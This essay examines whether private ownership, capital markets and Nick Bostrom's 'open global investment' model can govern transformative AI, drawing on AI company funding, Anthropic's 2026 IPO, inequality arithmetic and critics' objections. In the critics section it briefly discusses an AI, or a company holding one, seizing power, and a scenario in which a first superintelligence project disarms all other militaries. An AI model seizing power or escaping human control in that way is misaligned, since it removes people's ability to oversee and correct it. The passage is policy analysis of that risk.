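# Can markets and private investment govern the development of transformative AI?

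## Who pays for advanced AI, and what it means to govern it

Private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems with money from shareholders, lenders, suppliers and customers. These funders have some influence over what the companies build and how fast. Writers on AI policy disagree about how much that influence can achieve. Some think that private ownership, competition for capital and ordinary business law, with improvements, could govern the technology through its most dangerous years about as well as any realistic alternative. Others think AI development requires a designed regime, meaning institutions that governments or others create specifically to govern it, with a mandate, rules and powers of enforcement.

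The dispute matters most for transformative AI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) uses the term, roughly, for AI that could profoundly affect the economy, the labour market and national security if fully deployed. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.) A system able to do most office jobs more cheaply than people would qualify, even if few employers had adopted it yet. Bostrom also observed that no international organisation was running a leading AI project and that, as far as the public knew, no national government was either. Any governance of advanced AI at present therefore applies to companies or takes place inside them, so it helps to know how companies work.

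### Shares, votes and people outside the deal

A share is a unit of ownership, so someone who holds one of a company's 100 shares owns 1% of it. A share normally carries two legally separable rights. Cash-flow rights are a claim on profits, so a 1% owner gets 1% of any dividend. Voting rights are a say in company decisions, and that owner normally casts 1% of the votes when the company elects its board of directors. Bostrom sketches an AI company with three classes of shares, which all carry a claim on profits but have 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share.

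Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, separates voting rights from rights to profits more sharply than that. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of its stock but cannot vote any of it, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote but no claim on profits.

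The directors of an ordinary US company work mainly for its shareholders. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of those affected, but nobody tells them how much weight to give each. Anthropic is one of these companies, and its public purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run.

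An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, such as Google's in 2004. Before the sale, the company must file a prospectus with the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The prospectus is a long document that describes the company's finances, its ownership and the risks to buyers. In its prospectus, Anthropic tells buyers that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

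In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. A tannery that dumps its waste into a river saves money and sells cheaper leather, while fishermen downstream bear the loss. Its owners have no financial reason to stop until someone makes the tannery pay for the damage. An accident with advanced AI could likewise injure people who neither bought the product nor own stock in the company. Much of the argument about markets and AI concerns how much of the cost would fall on such people.

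### Who funds the main developers

Google and Meta fund their AI work largely from their advertising businesses. Stock-market investors have owned these businesses for years, in Google's case through its parent company, Alphabet. An investor who wants a stake in Google's AI laboratory has to buy shares in Alphabet, which also owns the search engine.

Something similar now holds for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. In June 2026, SpaceX raised $75 billion from the public at $135 a share, then a record (Wheatley, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX raises record-breaking $75B*). It wanted the money for AI as well as launches, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX seeks US$75 billion in record IPO to fund AI, launch* (2026). Some of the buyers had little choice, because an index fund buys whatever shares are on a published list. Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens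 at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026) put the deadline for funds that follow one family of lists at ten trading days. Savers with a pension in such a fund became part-owners of an AI developer without choosing to.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private. It filed preliminary papers for a public offering in June 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing that year, citing the work that safety and alignment would require, according to Ma (2026) in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. The window for an offering moved to 2027, according to Garfinkle (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*.

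The delay has not left OpenAI short of private money. In February it announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chip maker Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investment group SoftBank (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). The deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, so Amazon's $50 billion, if paid in full, buys a little under 6% of the company. By November OpenAI had reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, and a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it while owning 26% of the equity (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

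Anthropic is the best documented of the five because it recently had to publish a prospectus. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in the company and Google about $33 billion. Lichtenberg values their stakes at $161 billion and $147 billion at the offering price. Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans it may exchange for shares, and exchanging them all would raise its stake from 14.6% to 23.6%. Google agreed by contract to a 15% ceiling, according to Fortune (2026), which also reported that Microsoft and Nvidia committed $5 billion and $10 billion to Anthropic in late 2025. NPR put the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion.

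| Developer | Stock-market status, early December 2026 | Main shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | On the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026 | Amazon (14.6%), Google (13.4%), founders and staff; smaller stakes for Nvidia, Microsoft and other suppliers |
| OpenAI | Private; no listing before 2027 | OpenAI Foundation (26%); Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank |
| Google | Part of Alphabet, public since 2004 | Founders and stock-market investors |
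| Meta | Public since 2012 | Founder and stock-market investors |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, public since 12 June 2026 | Elon Musk and stock-market investors |

The same few companies often act as investors, suppliers and competitors in AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon and Google rent computing capacity to Anthropic, take a fee when customers buy Claude through their cloud services, and sell rival models of their own. SpaceX, whose models also compete with Claude, had a contract to rent supercomputers to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to a SpaceX filing reported by SiliconANGLE (2026).

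So a cloud company that owns part of Anthropic has interests beyond the return on its investment. It can gain from Anthropic's profits, from the fees Anthropic pays to rent its computers, or from winning a customer that Anthropic fails to keep. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, told the news outlet Axios that the ownership stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. These mixed interests make it hard to tell what Amazon or Google would want Anthropic to do about safety.

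### Anthropic's public offering

The sale of Anthropic's shares took under four weeks from the first public document to the last payment. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, left blank both the price and the number of shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, gave provisional figures of 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. Demand evidently exceeded that. A day later Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and raised the number of shares by almost a fifth, to 980 million. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, put the resulting value of the company at $1.5 trillion.

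The underwriters, the banks that ran the sale, also had an option to buy 15% more shares at the offer price, and they used all of it. Seven technology companies bought further shares directly from Anthropic in a private placement, a sale open only to chosen buyers. They were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Using the closing announcement from Anthropic (2026), the figures are as follows.

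| Part of the sale | Shares | Sum raised, before fees |
|---|---|---|
| Public offering, initial size | 980,000,000 | $81.3 billion |
| Underwriters' option | 147,000,000 | $12.2 billion |
| Private placement | 313,253,007 | $26.0 billion |
| Total | 1,440,253,007 | $119.5 billion |

Press reports give $81 billion, $107 billion or nearly $120 billion for the same event, depending on which rows the reporter added up. About $2 billion of the total went to existing shareholders selling their shares, not to the company.

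The sum also slightly overstates the new money. Google and AMD had already promised Anthropic financing on certain conditions, and $12.5 billion of what they paid in the placement counts toward those promises, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Google's share of the placement was about $10 billion. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), Nvidia committed the same amount, which leaves about $6 billion for the other five investors. All seven received Class N stock, which has the same claim on profits as the Class A stock sold to the public but no general vote. It becomes voting stock if the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

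Anthropic's public offering, the largest on record, sold roughly 8% of the company to the public. That estimate compares the 1.127 billion shares offered with a total of about 13.3 billion in issue, which is implied by Amazon's 14.6% stake of 1.94 billion shares. A value of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies some 18 billion shares, but that figure presumably also counts stock that employees and noteholders have yet to receive.

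In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculated from the prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the offering and still had $131 billion on hand. The company wanted more because it has promised to buy several hundred billion dollars' worth of computing over the coming years.

### Governing AI and merely shaping it

Sums of this size change what developers build. The claim that investors *govern* AI is stronger, and it needs a standard to be judged against, because "governance" can mean anything from board minutes to treaties. A system that governs a dangerous technology has to perform six functions, each of which some familiar regulator already performs.

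1. Setting aims. In the Clean Air Act, the US Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits on common pollutants that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety.
2. Covering all relevant actors. A new medicine needs the approval of the US Food and Drug Administration before anyone may market it in the country, whether the maker is a giant in New Jersey or a start-up in Basel.
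3. Gathering information. The Federal Reserve sends examiners into the largest US banks, where they can read internal records that the bank would never publish.
4. Stopping dangerous work. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people, and did not lift the order until November 2020.
5. Enforcing decisions. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks EU competition law up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.
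6. Answering to those affected. California's Public Utilities Commission hears from customers before it lets a power company raise its rates, and those who object can take its decisions to court.

Shaping AI is weaker than governing it. Anyone whose actions change what a developer builds, or when, is shaping AI. The difference is easy to see in aviation. Banks and leasing firms decide which airlines can afford new aircraft, which greatly affects how many planes fly and where. The aviation authority decides whether a type of aircraft may fly at all. Its decision binds every airline in its jurisdiction, and it can demand the test data and must defend its actions if someone sues. The buyers who put $119.5 billion into Anthropic's shares have certainly shaped AI, but the amount they spent isn't evidence of whether they perform any of the six functions.

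Private bodies have done some of these jobs for centuries, so this yardstick need not favour government. In 1760 the merchants and insurers who met at Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London set up a register of ships, and their surveyors graded hulls so that insurers could tell sound vessels from rotten ones. The surveyors gathered information well, but they had no power to stop a ship from sailing. An owner with a badly graded ship could still send it to sea if he could find a crew and do without cheap insurance. Public regulators fall short as well. The authority that grounded the 737 MAX had certified it as safe two years earlier.

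A single institution also doesn't have to perform all six functions. Bostrom, who thinks better of private ownership than most writers on the subject, says that ownership and control are "only half of the governance picture", and that the rules governments impose on AI companies are the other half. Asking which functions private investment can perform, and how reliably, therefore seems more useful than asking whether markets could replace the state altogether.

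Private investment could help govern AI through three channels. The most direct is investors' stakes in AI companies. Shareholders with votes help choose the directors, and those without votes can still press managers in private or sell their shares. Owners who wanted safer or slower work could use their stakes to set a company's aims or stop a project.

Capital markets influence developers less directly. A developer that has to keep raising money must keep satisfying investors, who read prospectuses and bid share prices up and down. In principle, investors could learn which companies are reckless and charge them more for capital. They would then be gathering information and, to some extent, enforcing a decision. But the need for money could also push a developer to move faster than it would like.

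The remaining channel is openness to foreign investors. When foreigners can buy shares, people outside the United States get a claim on the profits of companies whose products will affect them, and perhaps some influence too. That affects how many of the relevant actors the arrangement covers and whom it answers to. Bostrom thinks it may also make rival countries slightly less willing to race. All of this depends on the government of the country where the developer is incorporated (the host government) letting foreigners keep their shares, so Bostrom wants the US government to commit in advance not to force them to sell.

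## The case for governing through open global investment

Bostrom made the fullest case for governing AI through private ownership in a July 2025 working paper, revised that August. He calls his model open global investment (OGI). One or more companies develop AGI, people and governments around the world can buy shares in them, and the host government regulates the companies and commits not to seize them. He describes this as "basically the status quo" because present arrangements already resemble the model, though imperfectly. Other writers had proposed an American crash programme like the Manhattan Project or an international laboratory like CERN. Bostrom thought the less dramatic option deserved the same detailed treatment, if only so that people could compare them.

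Bostrom does not hold the view very firmly. In the discussion that followed on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, he said he could easily imagine coming to favour other approaches. He also means the model to be temporary, covering the years between now and full superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything). After that, he thinks governance may need rethinking from the beginning.

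### AGI Corp

Bostrom illustrates the model with an imaginary American company, AGI Corp, which leads the field. Its shares trade on a stock exchange, and individuals, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) around the world buy them. Even America's strategic rivals may buy shares, perhaps up to about 20% for any single country. Bostrom hopes that charities and other non-profits with a mission to benefit humanity will end up with a significant part of the stock.

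Anyone in the world could buy class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares, with 10 votes each, and class C shares, with 1,000 each, might be open only to citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI. Some class C shares could also go to the founders. The US government could use the right to buy class C shares in negotiations, for example to persuade other countries to join it in restricting chip exports.

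The vote counts are only illustrations, but any similar numbers would give the top class far more voting power than its share of the company. Suppose AGI Corp has 90 class A shares, 9 class B shares and one class C share. The class A holders own 90% of the company and cast 90 votes, and the class B holders cast another 90. The class C holder casts 1,000 of the 1,180 votes, or about 85%, but has a claim on only 1% of the profits. Bostrom says both votes and profits should ideally be spread widely, but how widely votes are spread would depend largely on who gets the class C shares.

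AGI Corp also has stronger internal controls than an ordinary large company, such as a board that meets more often and has its own resources for oversight. Friendly governments help it stay ahead with subsidies and tax breaks, and they can hold back its competitors by denying them advanced chips. The company can then buy those competitors, and the US government agrees not to enforce antitrust law against it.

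Investors are unlikely to put large sums into AGI Corp unless they expect to keep what they buy. American leaders would therefore pledge, ideally in statutes and treaties, not to nationalise the company or tax it punitively, and they would repeat the pledge from time to time. The company could further protect itself by keeping some data centres and intellectual property abroad, where the US government can't easily reach them.

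The most exotic protection Bostrom mentions is a remote off switch that would let foreign governments retaliate if the United States seized the company. Several governments would each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular messages to the company's American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine governments and a minimum of four messages, at least six governments would have to stop sending messages to halt the data centres. It is hard to imagine an American government agreeing to this.

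### One leading company or several

AGI Corp illustrates what Bostrom calls OGI-1, in which one company leads. In OGI-N there are several leading companies, so the host government has no single one to favour. This version therefore leaves out the special treatment and the takeovers, and looks much like the present.

He does not choose between the versions, because the choice depends on what kind of technology AGI turns out to be. If it resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, competing companies should give people lower prices and faster progress than a monopolist would. But a misaligned superintelligence, one that pursued goals its makers did not intend, could do irreversible damage. To prevent that, the leading company might need to pause so that its safety researchers could catch up, which would be very hard with a less scrupulous rival close behind.

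OGI-N requires very little that is new, and most of his points about feasibility fit it well, but it leaves the race between companies in place. OGI-1 gives the leader room to slow down, but only after the US government has chosen one company and denied licences to the others or forced them to merge. That intervention is about as drastic as those in the designed regimes he considers less realistic. A supporter who wants both the feasibility and the room to slow down has to explain how to get from one version to the other.

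The match between the status quo and the model has changed since he wrote. In mid-2025, investors could buy publicly traded shares in Alphabet, Meta and most of the important chip companies, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private. He thought large funds from friendly countries could probably negotiate stakes in the private companies, and everyone else could get a diluted share through firms such as SoftBank.

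He also listed reasons the private companies might want to stay private. Public companies must disclose information that helps competitors, their founders can lose control, and they face more lawsuits. An AI company might also struggle to explain to Wall Street analysts that it gave up billions in profit because it saw a 40% chance that its models were conscious. He suggested that such companies use special share classes and a public benefit charter. Anthropic had both when it went public in 2026. With xAI now part of SpaceX, OpenAI is the only one of the three whose shares ordinary investors cannot buy.

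Protection from seizure, by contrast, has weakened. In the summer of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would claim half of every "systemically important" AI company, from developers to chip makers, and pay the proceeds to Americans every year (Wu, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, 2026). The Cato Institute (2026) describes the method as a one-time 50% tax that companies would pay in stock, giving the government voting shares and board seats. Sam Altman reportedly offered the Trump administration a stake in OpenAI. By July the government already had a rapidly growing portfolio of stakes in private companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026). Bostrom would call a government stake with a veto a form of soft nationalisation and a weaker version of his model.

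He expected governments to want to seize AI companies because they were so profitable. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026) argued for nationalisation from nearly the opposite premise, that the leading laboratories do a lot of good but might never make money. Pledges against confiscation would not be much use to a company in that position, because its owners might be glad to sell.

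### Three reasons for relying on ownership

Bostrom gives three motives for the model, which are also the premises of his argument. He starts with the strength of property law. Courts have dealt with shares, contracts and takeovers for a long time, and investors know roughly what to expect from the courts. A new institution built for AGI would face its first serious test while the technology was changing fastest and everyone had the most to gain by breaking the rules. He thinks the older institutions are more likely to keep working, and that American courts would protect a foreign shareholder better than a treaty would protect a foreign state.

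This premise depends on the law in the host country. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that the next most likely home for a leading AGI company is China, where investors have weaker protection and the party can interfere as it likes. Bostrom replied that an OGI company in China would, by definition, have foreign investors who could rely on their rights. He said weak property law there makes such a company less likely but no less desirable. That seems logically right, but it also means the model offers no guidance for a Chinese company whose investors can't rely on their rights.

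Bostrom's next premise is that many of the owners should be powerful, because powerful shareholders will object if a government tries to take the company. Multinationals already do something similar when they build expensive infrastructure in countries with unreliable courts and bring in prominent local families as co-investors. American defence contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and putting factories in the right congressional districts. Bostrom thinks an AGI company would be a more tempting target than a defence contractor, and so would need more allies, because it might earn enormous profits while employing few people and putting many others out of work.

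Foreign ownership also matters to Bostrom because countries without a leading AI company could otherwise end up "dependent on the altruism of foreign powers", as he warned in a February 2026 interview, Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026). Buying shares would give people in these countries a stake in what happens elsewhere, and hosting data centres might give them a say. He also hopes that foreign shareholding would soften races between countries.

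The remaining premise is that OGI is more feasible than the government-run alternatives. Governments might need years or decades to negotiate a treaty and build an organisation on it, and they would have to find the money. OGI needs no treaty to start, and private investors pay for it. The executives and shareholders who run the industry now would also lose much less under OGI than under nationalisation, so they have less reason to fight OGI. In *Open Global Investment*, a summary of the debate, Algon (2025) estimated that OGI would take months to set up and the government-run alternatives would take years. As Bostrom says, this premise matters most if transformative AI is close. If there were thirty years to prepare, being able to start immediately would matter little.

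### Two vetoes and the rules behind them

Regulation is the other half of the model. In Bostrom's account, governments would have to set safety standards for advanced AI models and monitor whether developers met them. They would also have to protect consumers and elections, and help people who lost their jobs. He leaves the content of these rules outside the paper's scope because any model of AI development would need them. Other countries would make their own rules for AI products on their territory, and ideally all would agree on some basic international safeguards.

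The company and the host government together form what Bostrom calls "something of a dual veto structure". AGI Corp can decline to build a system if it would hurt the shareholders' long-term interests or conflict with the company's mission. The host government can forbid the company to release a system, or halt work on more advanced models until they meet its standards. Both must agree before anything goes ahead, whereas a nationalised project needs only the government's agreement, so Bostrom sees at least the potential for more checks under private ownership.

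A second veto adds less if the two parties make the same mistakes. Suppose the company and the government would each stop a reckless project half of the time. If their judgements are independent, together they will stop three-quarters of such projects. If they always make the same mistakes, because both fear that China will get there first, they will stop only half, no more than the government would alone. This worry is plausible, since Bostrom suggests "strategically invoking the specter of Chinese competition" as a way an AI company might fend off a shutdown.

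The value of the extra check also depends on the number of companies. He concedes that in OGI-N one company might hold back a harmful product only for a competitor to sell something similar. Each company can veto only its own work, so only the host government can stop a line of work across the industry, as is also the case when the government owns the project. The extra check is therefore worth most in OGI-1, which is harder to bring about than OGI-N.

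The government's veto is also in some tension with the protection of investors. A two-year halt on new models would wipe out much of a developer's value even if the government took no shares. The influential owners whom Bostrom counts on to resist confiscation would lose money from such a halt and might resist it too, so wide ownership might protect the company from its host government more than it should. A LessWrong commenter made a related point about individuals, writing that someone who owns part of a leading laboratory stands to lose a lot of money by supporting any regulation that would lower its valuation.

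A further problem is that officials need months or years to draft a regulation, and AI could change a great deal in that time. Bostrom compares the situation to a war, in which commanders have to use their judgement because nobody can run a campaign by issuing regulations. He therefore thinks that an OGI company may need unusually close ties with its government, which might begin with regular meetings between the company and a dedicated task force. The government could also place its own people inside the company, set up a permanent oversight board or, at the extreme, enter a public-private partnership. Closer ties would let officials see more and react faster, but would also make the two vetoes less independent, since officials who work alongside developers every day tend to adopt their point of view.

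In terms of the six functions of governance, the ownership half of the model helps somewhat to set aims and makes developers answerable to more people. The host government has to do most of the inspecting, stopping and enforcing. So the model is mainly a proposal about who should own AI companies while someone else governs them. The proposal is still worth debating, because ownership affects how willing the government will be to act and how strongly the companies will resist.

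### Would more of the world own it?

Bostrom argues that a private company could spread the gains from AI more evenly across the world than a public project would, though one might expect the opposite. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Economists calculate it from the Lorenz curve, which shows the share of the total held by the poorest 10% of people, the poorest 20%, and so on. If *B* is the area under this curve, the coefficient is 1 − 2*B*.

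If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, the Gini coefficient for ownership across the world's population would be about 0.96. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's people, so the Lorenz curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of humanity and then climbs in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle of ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021, and the coefficient is one minus twice that area, or 1 − 0.042 = 0.958.

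The coefficient for the world's wealth is about 0.89. Standard databases don't measure share ownership precisely, but it must be more unequal than wealth in general. The richest 1% of Americans, for example, own 54% of publicly traded shares but only about 35% of all wealth. Bostrom therefore guesses that the coefficient for the world's shares is between 0.90 and 0.92. Since this is below 0.96, he concludes that the open company would be less unequal than the nationalised project, both in financial gains and in influence.

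The arithmetic is correct, but it compares an average of all the world's companies with a particularly selfish form of nationalisation, and fairly small changes to either side of the comparison can reverse the result.

A nationalised project that gave 5% of its gains to foreigners would score about 0.91, level with the estimate for shares. If a fraction *p* of the world's people divide a fraction *s* of the gains equally, and everyone else divides the remainder equally, the coefficient is *s* − *p*, which in this case is 0.95 − 0.042. Public projects can include such a provision. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the United States would hold 52% of the equity in a government-led project, and another 10% would be reserved for all countries that agree to stop training the most advanced models themselves. Half of that 10% would be split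 equally between countries and half by population.

Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom imagines the United States taxing AI profits and sending a fraction of 1% of its GDP abroad as aid, which he thinks could be ample if AI made the world extremely rich. Although a government that had just nationalised its AI industry might be less generous, it could also give aid on this scale.

The private company's coefficient should also be rechecked, because founders, employees and early investors own much more of an AI developer than they would of a typical listed firm. If a tiny group owns a fraction *x* of a company and the rest is distributed like the world's shares in general, the coefficient is roughly 0.91 + 0.09*x*, which exceeds 0.958 once the group owns a little more than half.

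Anthropic's employees own about 15% of the company, if their stake is worth the estimated $232 billion and the whole company is worth $1.5 trillion. Amazon and Google own another 28%, which belongs indirectly to their millions of shareholders, and the public bought about 8%. Little is known about who ultimately owns the rest. The table shows what different assumptions imply.

| Who gets what | Gini coefficient |
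|---|---|
| Nationalised project, nothing for foreigners (Bostrom) | 0.96 |
| Nationalised project, 5% for foreigners | 0.91 |
| Nationalised project, 10% for foreigners | 0.86 |
| All the world's shares (Bostrom) | 0.90–0.92 |
| Anthropic's profits, if only employees count as a tiny group | 0.92 |
| Anthropic's profits, if everyone except Amazon, Google and the public does | 0.97 |
| Anthropic's shareholder votes, with 50.1% for the founders and the rest spread like ordinary shares | 0.96 |

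Anthropic's true figure for profits is probably between 0.92 and 0.97, since some of the money in early investment funds comes from pension schemes and university endowments. So an open company might distribute profits slightly more equally than nationalisation without any sharing, but would distribute them clearly less equally than nationalisation with a 10% share for foreigners.

Anthropic does no better than the nationalised project on influence, and the figure in the table makes it look better than it is, because employees also hold some of the other votes. Ordinary listed companies have a milder version of the same problem. Three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies of the S&P 500. Bostrom answers that voters in a democracy also hand their power to a few representatives. He adds that it is optimistic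 to assume every American would have equal influence over a secret government project. During the Second World War, only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman learned about it only after becoming president. That is a good reason to distrust the 0.96 for a nationalised project as a measure of influence, but Anthropic's votes are still just as unequal.

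Bostrom also expects taxes to widen the gap in the open company's favour, because governments would tax its profits and spend the money on their citizens. But as he notes in an appendix, tax from a company goes mainly to the country where it is incorporated, so taxing an American AGI company would help poorer Americans more than people in other countries. His point that competition between companies could pass some of the profits on to customers through lower prices seems stronger, since those customers might live anywhere.

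Most of the world's people would own next to nothing under either a nationalised project or an open company. Compared with nationalisation, an open company mainly moves the gains from ordinary Americans to wealthier people in the United States and abroad. Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would each have very little influence. He suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf, but someone would still have to give those organisations the money.

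### What critics objected to

Several readers on LessWrong thought Bostrom had merely given the present situation a new name. One summarized the model as letting companies do what they like and seeing what happens. Bostrom replied that in his model the government regulates companies, or perhaps partners with them, rather than running a project itself or handing one over to an international body.

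Algon compared OGI-N with the status quo feature by feature, using personal judgement where Bostrom gave no opinion. Both leave the industry in private hands and need no massive public funding. The heads of the laboratories are in control under the status quo, but share control with the host government under OGI-N. Algon rated the ability to enforce safety standards as low under the status quo and medium under OGI-N. These differences come from regulation, which the paper leaves open, so the critics have a point about the half it does describe.

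Others complained that the model does nothing to stop an AI, or a company with a powerful AI, from seizing power. Bostrom accepted that it "doesn't particularly address" an AI that tries to take over, but said that all governance models share this problem, and that his at least has two points at which someone could say no. A member of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, disputed that all models share the problem, arguing that an international ban would deal with it directly because nobody would build the dangerous system. Another commenter defended OGI-1, in which the leading company has no close competitor and can afford costly precautions.

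Bostrom expects the host government to watch for a company trying to seize power, and he points out that people inside a government laboratory could try the same thing. But a government can only restrain a company that is weaker than itself. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to build superintelligence might quickly automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. After that, neither the law nor a shareholder vote would bind it. Forethought calls this speculative, but if it is even roughly right, the host government would have to use its veto before the danger is obvious, when investors would object most strongly.

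A milder version of the same worry is that the model, though meant to be temporary, could become permanent without anyone choosing that. One commenter argued that an AGI company that had become the most valuable firm in history could easily defend its structure against anyone who wanted to replace it.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, objected that OGI would legitimise an immense reward for the founders and early investors of AI companies, who in his view have made the world less safe. He said he had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion because he did not want to add to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster. By the public offering, a stake from that round would have grown up to 1,500-fold, before dilution from later share issues. As he remembered the offer,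 the manager of a separate investment vehicle would have held the votes, so safety-minded investors would have improved the company's reputation without gaining any say in its decisions.

Bostrom answered that hardly anyone's income in a capitalist economy depends on how they affect existential risk. People invested under the existing rules, and he thinks there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. Praise and blame may be better tools. Governments could still redistribute some of the gains, for example with an extra 10% tax on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, or above 1% of GDP.

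He offered these thresholds only as examples, but neither would affect anyone at Anthropic. One per cent of American GDP is around $300 billion, which is more than the estimated combined holdings of all the company's employees. He said that a tax approaching 100% would count as confiscation and be incompatible with his model, but that there was "plenty of room below that" for society to choose. The Sanders plan, at 50%, falls within that range. The paper does not settle whether the plan would be legitimate redistribution or the kind of seizure that the host government is supposed to renounce.

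His reply also deals better with the past than with the future. Wei Dai was worried about incentives as well as fairness, and promising now to leave future fortunes alone gives more people a reason to start or finance risky laboratories. A presumption against retroactive confiscation still allows new terms for new investors. For example, one participant in the discussion thought the leaders of an AGI project should perhaps permanently give up any chance of owning more than a few million dollars. Participants also discussed a contract that would bind each major owner only if the others signed too.

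Charlie Steiner, an AI safety researcher, argued that the pursuit of profit can corrupt the people in a company until they act against the public interest. He gave the tobacco and fossil fuel industries as classic cases. A company can select people who don't mind doing this, or persuade or coerce those who do. He also feared that the builders of a superintelligence might secretly shape it to serve themselves ahead of everyone else, including their shareholders.

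Bostrom replied that "tunneling", in which insiders divert a company's resources to their own ends, is a risk in every company, but that officials, university heads and charity executives also misuse their positions, so critics would need a reason to think companies are worse. He doubted that research on corruption could settle the question and thought the answer might depend on how much one trusts the particular people who would lead a corporate or government project. This is a fair answer to the fear about insiders, but it doesn't fit the tobacco example, because tobacco executives served their shareholders very well while harming their customers. His answer to that kind of harm is regulation, and he agreed that governments could forbid AI companies to make money in especially damaging ways.

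Steiner accepted that such a ban would be consistent with the model but thought it would undermine the argument for the model. Bostrom recommends OGI partly because it costs governments little and suits the companies' present owners. Those advantages shrink once the government spends heavily on socially useful AI and bans some of the most profitable products. Bostrom answered that governments could choose whether to buy shares, and that the companies would still prefer this arrangement to nationalisation or closure. He may be right, but the model then has a light version that would be easy to adopt and a strict version that might be safe, and he defends the feasibility of the strict version less thoroughly.

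The pseudonymous commenter Haiku rejected the whole enterprise, arguing that the only safe AGI at present is no AGI and that most people do not consent to the risk. Bostrom conceded that open global investment is presumably the wrong approach for anyone who wants to stop AGI completely, but he thinks researchers are more likely to align AI than governments are to shut it down. Another reader asked whether the model would do harm if alignment proved too hard and the world needed a long pause.

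Open global investment might even help with a short pause. In OGI-1, the leading company could choose to stop for some months, and in either version the host government could order a domestic halt. A long pause would require other countries to stop too, and owning shares in an American company would give the Chinese government at best a weak reason to agree. In January 2026, Forethought compared an international project with regulated private enterprise and tentatively preferred the project, largely because it thought a monopoly would leave more time to deal with misalignment and other risks. Its main concerns about the project were bureaucracy, poor decisions and the concentration of power, and it thought well-regulated private companies might do better on those points.

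## The case for making AI companies pay for the risks they create

Bostrom leaves safety rules for AI to governments. Other writers think the companies that already do business with AI developers could do part of this job. An insurer can charge a careless developer more, a large customer can buy elsewhere, and an investor can refuse to fund it. This would give developers a financial reason to be careful even before legislatures act.

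Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe four market mechanisms for governing AI: insurance, auditing and certification, procurement standards, and due diligence by investors. They want these to work alongside regulation and do not claim that market forces alone can adequately protect society. They argue that many large companies hold back from using AI because they cannot judge what might go wrong, so a developer that could show its systems were safe should sell more of them.

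### Four ways to make risk expensive

An insurer examines a company before covering it and charges careful companies less than reckless ones, which it may refuse to cover. Tomei and colleagues give the example of commercial property in areas prone to natural disasters. When premiums rose, owners fitted new roofs and made other repairs to get better rates. They also updated their valuations and accepted higher deductibles (the part of a loss that the owner pays), which lowered their premiums without making the buildings safer.

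The new roofs are a success for the mechanism, but conditions were unusually good. Insurers can inspect a roof, and they know from decades of storm claims what a better one is worth. The owner also wants to avoid damage to the building. An AI accident might mainly hurt people outside the company, and insurers have no comparable record of AI claims.

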